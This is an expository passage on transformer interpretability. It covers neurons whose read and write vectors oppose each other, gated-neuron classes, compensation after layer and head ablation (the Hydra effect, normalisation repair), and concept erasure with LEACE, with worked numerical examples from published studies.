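Interventions can show whether a model uses the information that probes can read from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read depth, distance and the most recent unclosed bracket from small transformers trained on bracket sequences. Removing the directions for depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it. The layer where information is easiest to read can also be the wrong place to intervene. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of one model on synthetic conversations, a conversation partner's level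 of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8. Changing it there had no effect, but the same change past the midpoint of the network did.

Middle layers can also make a model seem less knowledgeable than it is. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied 17 models and found cases in which a middle layer favours a wrong answer and late layers correct it.

A probe's failure at a late layer is poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. In GELU-4L, little of the output of attention head L0H2 remains after layer 2, but the head writes the same kind of signal again on the next input. Even a model whose weights have been edited to remove a fact can still produce that fact at an intermediate layer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned Llama 2 model for the year of a party. The model answered 2004, but a decoder they had trained on layer 28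 gave the correct year, 2005.

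## Neurons that write the opposite of what they read

The erasers in GELU-4L were attention heads, and Janiak and colleagues had to run the model on hundreds of samples to find them. For an MLP neuron, the weights alone give a first indication. If the cosine similarity between its read and write vectors is strongly negative, the neuron may be an eraser.

Suppose a neuron in two dimensions has read vector (1, 0) and write vector (−0.6, 0). Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the stream is (2, 1), its dot product with the read vector is 2, so the neuron fires at 2. It adds 2 × (−0.6, 0) = (−1.2, 0) to the stream, which becomes (0.8, 1). If the stream is (−2, 1), the dot product is −2, so the neuron does not fire and the stream stays the same.

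The cosine in this example is −1, yet 40% of the signal survives, because cosine does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. The dot product of the two weight vectors determines how much of the signal the neuron removes. Here it is −0.6, so the neuron removes 60%. A dot product of −1 would remove the whole signal, and −2 would reverse its direction without changing its size.

Normalisation also changes how much of a signal a neuron erases. In a real network, a neuron reads the stream after division by σ but writes to the undivided stream. With σ = 3, the same neuron has an activation of 2/3, writes (−0.4, 0) and removes only 20% of the signal. Where the stream's norm is larger, a neuron needs larger weights to erase the same share of a signal.

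Real neurons rarely reach a cosine of −1. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the cosines for two GPT-2 models and a small Pythia model and found that they hardly go beyond ±0.8. A neuron with read vector (1, 0) and write vector (−0.6, 0.45) has a cosine of −0.8. When the stream is (2, 1), this neuron writes (−1.2, 0.9), which changes the stream to (0.8, 1.9). It removes part of what it read and adds 0.9 to the second coordinate, which it didn't read.

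Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite read and write vectors, and most of them were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among the results they did not fully understand. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) found something similar from activations in Meta's OPT models. Some early neurons in those models detect a particular token and remove information about that token from the residual stream.

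### Neurons with a gate

GPT-2 and OPT are older designs. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have three weight vectors instead of two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, worked out what the cosine method can tell about them. In the common SwiGLU version, a neuron adds this to the stream:

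Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Here x is the normalised stream, w_gate is the gate vector, w_in is the linear input vector and w_out is the output vector. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28.

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by two cosines, one between w_in and w_out and the other between w_gate and w_out. They keep the sign of the first but use only the absolute value of the second, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips the second cosine's sign without changing the neuron's behaviour. They treat anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero, which gives six classes. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model.

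| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Size of cosine of w_gate and w_out | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

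In a typical depletion neuron, all three vectors lie roughly along one line, so the direction that opens the gate is also the direction the neuron removes. In a conditional depletion neuron, the gate reads a different direction. In Gerstner and Schütze's example, w_in and w_out concern the word "review" and the gate detects that a verb should come next, so the neuron weakens "review" only in that case. A gate is an obvious way to build the conditional deletion that Elhage and colleagues had considered.

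The gate can also turn removal into addition. Let s be the amount of the stream that lies along w_in. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron changes s by

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · w_out) × s

For a depletion neuron of either kind, w_in · w_out is negative. If the gate value is positive, s shrinks. If it is negative, Swish is slightly negative too, so the two minus signs cancel and s grows.

Suppose the neuron from the first example has a gate vector of (0, 1). When the stream is (2, 1), the gate value is 1 and Swish gives 0.73. The neuron writes 0.73 × 2 × (−0.6) = −0.88 along the first coordinate, which falls from 2 to 1.12. When the stream is (2, −1), Swish gives −0.27, so the neuron writes +0.32 and the first coordinate rises to 2.32. With the same weights, the neuron removes 44% of the signal in the first case and adds 16% in the second.

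### Twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

Enrichment is much more common than depletion. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Small numbers of depletion neurons appear, mainly in the last few layers. Some models, especially the OLMo ones, also have a band of conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers. In OLMo-1B, these are most common in layer 9 of 16, where they make up 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%).

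A negative median therefore means only that more than half of late neurons have an at least slightly negative cosine, and few pass the threshold to count as erasers. The threshold is also generous, since a neuron with a cosine of exactly −0.5 puts only a quarter of its output's squared length along w_in. Such a value is far beyond chance, but "depletion" may describe only a small part of what the neuron does.

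The location also differs from that in GPT-2, where strongly opposed neurons are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models have a different internal structure, and it is a good reason not to assume that erasure happens in the same place in different designs. Depletion neurons also do not seem to be the main source of the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured, because that opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where enrichment neurons dominate in most of these models.

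Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons perform "residual sharpening", removing attributes that the model does not need for predicting the next token. They borrow the term from an earlier account of the stages a model goes through to make a prediction. Their evidence for this hypothesis is the location of the neurons and the direction of their weights, and they planned ablations to test it.

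### A neuron that removes and adds "again"

Their most closely examined depletion neuron, number 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows why it is risky to infer a neuron's function from its weights. Its w_in and w_out have a cosine similarity of −0.85, and it writes along the direction of "again" and close variants of that word. From these weights, one would expect it to counteract whatever the residual stream holds along that direction.

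*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded the neuron's gate and input values over about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data. At 67.7% of positions, the signs of these values mean that the neuron lowers "again". When it does so most strongly, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may help the model choose these words over the similar "again".

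At another 17.34% of positions, the gate value is negative and the neuron promotes "again" when the residual stream already points toward it. The largest of these activations often occur where "again" is the correct or a plausible next word, such as after "once". Their maximum size is 1.58, compared with 5.12 for the suppressing activations, because Swish can only go slightly below zero. A tool that recorded only the strongest activations would have missed them.

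Small negative values can have large effects. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function, in a small set of neurons chosen for another property, sharply damaged the models' grammar. For the "again" neuron, though, the evidence is only a record of when it fires. Nobody in these two studies switched it off to see whether "again" became more or less likely.

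### Suppression neurons

Another way to find neurons that work against a prediction is to look only at what they write. Gurnee and colleagues applied the unembedding to each neuron's write vector. They call a neuron a suppression neuron if it clearly lowers the logits of a small, related set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One such neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Prediction neurons instead raise the logits of a set of tokens.

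Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, then the balance shifts suddenly toward suppression neurons at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, and largely the same one in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one whose probability they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is more active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues infer that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens together produce a better-calibrated estimate. McDougall and colleagues gave a similar explanation for head 10.7.

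Gerstner and Schütze's counts for OLMo-7B show almost no overlap between suppression neurons and depletion neurons. Of 410 suppression neurons, 409 are in the orthogonal output and proportional change classes, one is a conditional depletion neuron, and none is a depletion neuron. The exact split is uncertain because a gated neuron can fire positively or negatively, and Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign from the weights, using a rule they do not much trust.

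There is still a reason for the two groups to differ. A depletion neuron can respond when the stream points away from a word by pushing it back toward that word. For example, the conditional depletion neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B raises "these" when the stream points away from "these" and toward words like "today" and "nowadays". This makes sense in text where "these days" could come next. Removing a direction from the stream can therefore make a word more likely.

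A neuron can also suppress a word without reading any prediction of it. If it fires on "Eiffel Tower" and makes "Paris" less likely, its read and write vectors may have a cosine near zero. Unlearning can turn existing neurons into suppressors, and searching the unlearned model only for strongly negative cosines could miss them.

### From capacity to effect

A negative cosine shows that a neuron would remove a signal if the signal were present, the gate were open and nothing else wrote the signal back. Only an intervention can show that the neuron erases a particular signal on real inputs. The closest experiments so far change groups of neurons rather than single ones, or choose neurons by a property other than the cosine.

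*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) trained non-gated models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters. For each neuron, it took the dot product of the write vector with an effective read vector, averaged over real inputs to account for the nonlinear function and the normalisation. In the largest model, the dot product was negative for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. This share can't be compared with the 3.8% of OLMo-7B's neurons in the two depletion classes, because it counts every negative value and comes from a model with a different design.

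Oh and colleagues then shuffled the write vectors among the neurons of each layer partway through training and resumed training. Each neuron's new write vector turned toward the one paired with its read vector in an undisturbed run, while the read vectors barely moved. Training evidently turns a neuron's write vector toward a direction that depends on its read vector. But when the shuffle came early enough, the loss recovered completely even though the write vectors got only about halfway back, so the model did not need the original pairing to predict equally well.

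They also reversed the write vectors of the opposed neurons in trained models, which shifted the output toward common tokens. The direction in which these neurons write therefore affects the predictions. But reversal turns removal into addition, so it changes the stream twice as much as ablating the neurons would. The result also does not show which signal any one neuron was removing.

The pattern seems to require natural text. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on the same tokens in random order, the strongest neurons no longer had consistently opposed read and write vectors. In the 405-million-parameter model, about seven in ten neurons work against what they read, pass their output to later layers and barely change the logits. This is consistent with neurons clearing or revising intermediate signals, but Oh and colleagues leave open what the opposition is for. Much of a layer's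 resistance also comes from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which the cosine between a single neuron's read and write vectors doesn't measure.

Ablating another group, the entropy neurons, shows how a neuron can make a prediction less likely without erasing it. Entropy neurons write along directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. Their output lengthens or shortens the final residual stream, so the last normalisation flattens or sharpens the whole probability distribution. Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, and both are conditional depletion neurons.

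In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) ablated entropy neurons in several other models by replacing their activations with averages. Their prompts stated a falsehood and then repeated its opening words, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". On this prompt, the ablation changed Phi-1.5's answer from "English" to "Japanese".

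Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had first given neither the stated answer nor the learned one, ablating the chosen neurons changed 2.5% of its answers to the stated one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. When it had first given the learned answer, only 0.4% changed to the stated one. Tighidet and colleagues selected the neurons for where they write, without regard to the cosine, so this is weak evidence about depletion neurons. But it shows that a neuron can make copying less likely without writing the negative of the copied word.

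Janiak and colleagues' causal test for attention heads could settle the question for a single neuron, if someone also removed the neuron to see whether the signal survives. A graded version of the test would have to account for the gate. In a depletion neuron, the gate value and the linear input both grow with the signal, so the amount removed can grow faster than the signal. If the neuron from the first example had a gate vector of (1, 0), it would remove 44% of a signal of 1 and 106% of a signal of 2. A test that looked for removal proportional to the signal would not find it here, even though the neuron opposes the signal in the intact model.

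## Compensation when a layer or head is removed

When McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model, they found both relaxed erasure, where late MLP layers suppressed the model's answer less, and backup, where some attention layers promoted it more.

### Removing whole layers from a Chinchilla model

The model had 32 layers and the same design as Chinchilla, a larger language model from DeepMind. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 unfinished statements of fact that it could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt they tracked the logit of the token the intact model rated most likely. They subtracted from it the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

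For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated.

To find out where the difference came from, they compared each later layer before and after an ablation:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace one layer's output with its output on a different prompt.
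3. Record the direct effects again and subtract the first set from the second.

A single replacement gave noisy results, so the results are averages over 15 replacements. On average, the ablated layer's own direct effect dropped to about zero. Information only flows forward, so earlier layers can't change, and any change in a later layer is a response to the ablation.

In one example, researchers ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then raised the answer's logit by much more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

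Adding up these changes gives what McGrath and colleagues call the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer m,

CE = Σ ΔDE (attention layers after m) + Σ ΔDE (MLP layers from m onwards)

where ΔDE is the change in a layer's direct effect. Suppose the ablated layer had added 2.0 to the answer's logit. A later attention layer goes from 0.5 to 1.3, and the later MLP layers together go from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

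The real figures were similar to this example. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. The researchers also fitted a line of compensatory effect against direct effect for each attention layer. A slope of 0.7 would mean that compensation restores 0.7 of a logit for every logit lost. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still did some harm.

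The line fitted best at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the response. This does not mean that the model restored 92% of the loss. The relationship did not hold near either end of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect to restore, and very late layers had few layers after them that could respond.

The balance between the two responses also changed with depth. When an early layer was ablated, changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but their own breakdown shows hardly any attention layer taking over at that depth.

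On these prompts, the erasing MLP layers make a correct answer less likely. They might still improve predictions on ordinary text, as with head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, and McGrath and colleagues list recalibration as an open question. They also don't know whether layer 20 restored anything besides the logit. Layer 18 may have written other information that later layers needed, and the direct effect on one token would not show whether layer 20 restored it.

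### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time, on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how the logit of the correct next token changed. They define self-repair as Δlogit − ΔDE, the change in that logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. This value can also be negative: if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by 0.7, it is −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2. They call this breakage, because the ablation has made later components work less well.

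A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair, but it was usually partial.

Self-repair varies widely between tokens and between heads. Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear self-repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from very little to more than the whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a head that had been helping raised the correct token's logit. Another head in the same model had significant direct effects, but they had no clear relationship to the change in the logit when the researchers removed it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute compensation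 to counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model.

Some of the noise could come from the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that results differed greatly between replacement prompts, so they averaged over 15. Rushing and Nanda describe only one replacement text per run, so a token-by-token plot would include that variation.

Partial self-repair is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know which heads matter for a task. Heads differ greatly in importance, so one with a very large effect will usually still stand out after the model has compensated for half of it. Rushing and Nanda expect more mistakes with borderline heads, especially if the model compensates for some much more than others.

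### Neurons that erase less

To see which parts of an MLP layer respond, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most, they picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most after the ablation. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation.

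Removing a signal also removes some of the erasure it had caused, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole raised the correct token's logit on almost all of these tokens, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the erasing neurons inside it.

The way the researchers chose neurons somewhat exaggerates this pattern. Picking the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that started low, even if the changes are partly random. Choosing neurons on one set of tokens and measuring them on another would remove that bias.

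A few neurons can do much of the repair. Each MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when the researchers ablated a head in layer 30, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Across four models, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely changed, while the other 40% made small changes that partly cancelled out, so the repairs by the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

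The neurons that compensate also differ from one prompt to another. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. They suggest a link to the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, each of which lowers the logits of a small group of related tokens. If so, different neurons would compensate for different predictions, and a head would have no fixed set of compensating neurons that a researcher could find once and switch off.

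### Repair by the final normalisation

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. This is surprising because Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. The final normalisation is the only later step that can compensate for a removed head.

Let r be the final residual stream, S the number that the normalisation divides it by, and w the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct token. The original logit is w·r / S. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream to r + Δ and the divisor to S′, so the new logit is

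w·(r + Δ) / S′ = (S/S′) × (w·r / S) + (S/S′) × (w·Δ / S)

The first bracket is the original logit. The second, w·Δ / S, is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose a logit is 15, removing a head changes that head's direct effect on the logit by −0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.21 instead of −0.5. Self-repair is 0.29, or 58% of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

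The effect can be this large because the first term depends on the whole logit, while the second depends only on one head's share of it. When that share is small, a 2% increase in everything else can make up for much of its loss.

But this kind of repair can't restore information about which token is correct. It multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so it widens whatever gaps remain after the ablation. With a factor of 1.02, a 10-logit lead of one token over another grows to 10.2, whether or not the leading token is correct.

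This repair happens only if removing the head shrinks the stream's length and so the divisor. Rushing and Nanda checked this on one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of them with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the intact head's direct effect had also been to raise it.

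Across models and layers, they estimate that normalisation gives back around 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise treating this number as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Dividing by small direct effects produced extreme percentages, so they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100. They say that, because of this limit, the figure could partly mean that normalisation gives back more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

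In places the paper describes this figure as 30% of the self-repair rather than 30% of the direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 and the model restores 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to run without LayerNorm. These models can be used to isolate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair, because any self-repair that remains in them must come from heads and neurons.

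The role of normalisation also depends on the type of intervention. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. In the neurons they checked, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. They accept that normalisation does cause self-repair when researchers delete a signal.

### Dividing up the repair

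Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources together on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 XL, they set to zero the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name's lead over the repeated name, leaving out copy-suppression heads. They then split the difference between the expected and the actual damage:

D − H = R + B + N

After the ablation, the correct name's lead fell by 0.97 logits less than the direct effect that was removed. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this repair, and the net change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute accounted for 0.51. The remaining 0.14 or so came from the final normalisation.

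Without normalisation, released copy suppression makes up 39% of the response, the same share that McDougall and colleagues found for the two negative heads in GPT-2 Small. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the ablations differed.

Gupta and colleagues call B the backup response, but it also includes any MLP neurons that erase less, so 0.32 is probably an underestimate of how much of the repair was relaxed opposition. B became more important as they removed more heads, and it was at least twice as large as R when they removed 20 or more.

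They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct effect, then measured how far the correct name's lead fell. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in the correct name's lead | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
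| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The fall is negative in the three smallest models, which means the correct name's lead grew slightly after the ablation. In the two largest, about two-thirds of the damage reached the output.

One reason is that the smaller models had more suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The logit lens also showed the lead rising above its final value partway through the four smaller models and then falling back. In the two largest models, the lead was highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and that suppression then corrects the excess. In checkpoints from training, suppression broadly followed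 the size of the overshoot, but they did not intervene during training to test whether one causes the other.

The other reason is a smaller net response from the remaining attention heads. This response made up for about 80% of the loss left after the release of suppression in the 410M model, but about 9% in the 12B model. The 12B model still has backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded most at their original outputs, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07 logits. Other heads may have moved in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the benefit, but they have not tested this. The response was also more spread out in the 12B model, where 34 heads were needed to cover 90% of the positive changes, compared with one in the 1B model.

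Pythia-6.9B repaired only 32% here, although it is about as large as the Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found 70%. The 70% is therefore not a general figure for models of that size. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the 70% comes from removing whole layers on factual prompts and the 32% from removing selected heads on sentences about two people.

### Why models compensate

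McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling. A model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate for losing one looks like a waste of parameters.

If an eraser improves the intact model's predictions, as copy suppression does in GPT-2 Small, then its weaker output after an ablation is a side effect of how it normally works. Backup is harder to explain than this relaxed erasure, because a component starts doing something it did little or not at all before the ablation.

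Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes this compensation. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout or any other method that randomly skips layers. Dropout might still increase compensation in models that use it, such as GPT-2. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, producing a kind of "natural dropout". Redundancy would then help the model during training, even if it has no use afterwards. They did not look for such breakages, so there is no evidence for this idea yet.

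Rushing and Nanda discuss a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can correct the same error. Normally an early head does so, and its output signals to later heads that the error has been corrected. If a researcher removes the early head, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

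Several observations fit this idea. Four of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads copy names on more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, these heads began copying names on the indirect-object task too.

They also tested whether a head responds to its own output by adding the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input and running the model again. The more they added, the smaller the head's direct effect became. This would be expected if the output serves as a signal that the head's task is already done. However, some other heads became stronger under the same treatment.

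Patrawala and colleagues also found evidence of compensation. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer in many cases wrote in the same direction as that contribution, partly replacing it, especially early in the network. They caution that the removal puts the model in a state it would never reach in normal use, and that the effect may be unrelated to the correction they were studying.

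The iterative inference hypothesis can't explain every head. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads (which continue repeated sequences) and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to show self-repair. Some tasks also depend on several heads acting in a particular order, which is hard to reconcile with many interchangeable heads each reducing the error.

The last explanation is that some self-repair is an artefact of ablation. Ablating a component can produce a combination of activations that no real input would cause, and training doesn't prepare the model to respond sensibly to it. Repair by normalisation is a clear example, since it follows arithmetically from shortening a vector. Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases may be equally uninteresting. To reduce the risk of such artefacts, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed,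 or changing only selected paths between components.

However, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do not look like a general reaction to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones similar to the three name movers in depth, in how much removing them damaged the task and in how much it changed the output. They kept the 16 closest matches. After removing each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had increased.

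A ranking's score is the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. Removing the name movers gave a score of 0.94, while removing the matched sets gave 0.40 on average. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of particular heads. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backup heads stand out more clearly, so normalisation did not produce the signal.

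A network can also compensate for damage to its weights. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads still ran, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The correct name's lead fell by only 0.54 logits, so the rest of the network made up for 68% of the loss.

The ablations and the rounding were done without retraining, so every other weight in the model stayed the same. Unlearning usually involves further training, which can change the erasers and backup components as well as the part it is meant to damage. That training could strengthen their response or remove it, and the amount of self-repair in an ablation experiment does not predict which will happen.

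## Concepts removed from activations that later layers rebuild

Concept erasure removes one kind of information from the residual stream, whichever components wrote it, whereas an ablation removes everything that one component wrote. Erasure often leaves in place the evidence from which the model computed the concept, and in several recent experiments the concept soon became readable again in later layers.

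### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formula for such an edit, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), and proved that it achieves a property called linear guardedness. Let x be an activation vector and z the label of a concept, such as a token's part of speech. The activations linearly guard z if no linear predictor b + Wx predicts z better than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss often used to train probes.

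Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to a simple condition: the average activation is the same for every class. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If all classes share one average, the predictor can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a predictor that leans slightly towards the difference beats the constant. The same condition can be written with covariances:

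Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(z = j) × (E[xᵢ | z = j] − E[xᵢ])

Here zⱼ is 1 if the label is j and 0 otherwise. The covariances are all zero exactly when the class averages are equal, so an eraser only has to zero the covariances.

Many edits do this, including one that replaces every activation with the same vector. Among edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a concept that is a single number, the formula is

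r(x) = x − g × gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and g lists the covariance of each coordinate with the concept.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z + n and n, where z is +1 or −1 equally often and n is unrelated noise. If n = 2, the activation is (3, 2) when z = 1 and (1, 2) when z = −1. LEACE maps both to (2, 2), which removes z and keeps n. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also remove z, but it would remove n from that coordinate too.

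Removing only the direction that a probe uses is a weaker edit. The best probe in this example subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives z exactly. Projecting out its direction, (1, −1), turns the two activations into (2.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so a new probe can still do better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this failure in trained models and recommends fitting a new probe to the edited activations before interpreting an ablation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), retrained probes could still identify the language of a maths problem after directions estimated to carry it were removed. That study did not pass the edited activations through later layers, so the probes were using information that the edits had failed to remove, rather than information that later layers had rebuilt.

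Even when the edit works perfectly, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose an activation is always 2 or −2 for one class and 1 or −1 for the other, with both signs equally common in each class. Both classes average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet the absolute value reveals the class. The next MLP layer could make the concept linearly readable by using two neurons to compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

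*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tries to close this gap by learning a projection that matches the whole distribution of each class instead of only its average. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor without doing damage, unless we know in detail how the data is generated.

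The guarantee also concerns averages over the whole dataset. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from short biographies encoded by BERT, an earlier transformer, then used the erased encodings to predict people's professions. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased encodings, the gap rose to 0.158, probably because the average encodings for women and men can match overall but still differ within a profession such as nursing.

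### Erasing at every layer

LEACE promises nothing about the layers after the edit. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input of every layer:

1. Fit an eraser to the activations entering the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to what comes out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

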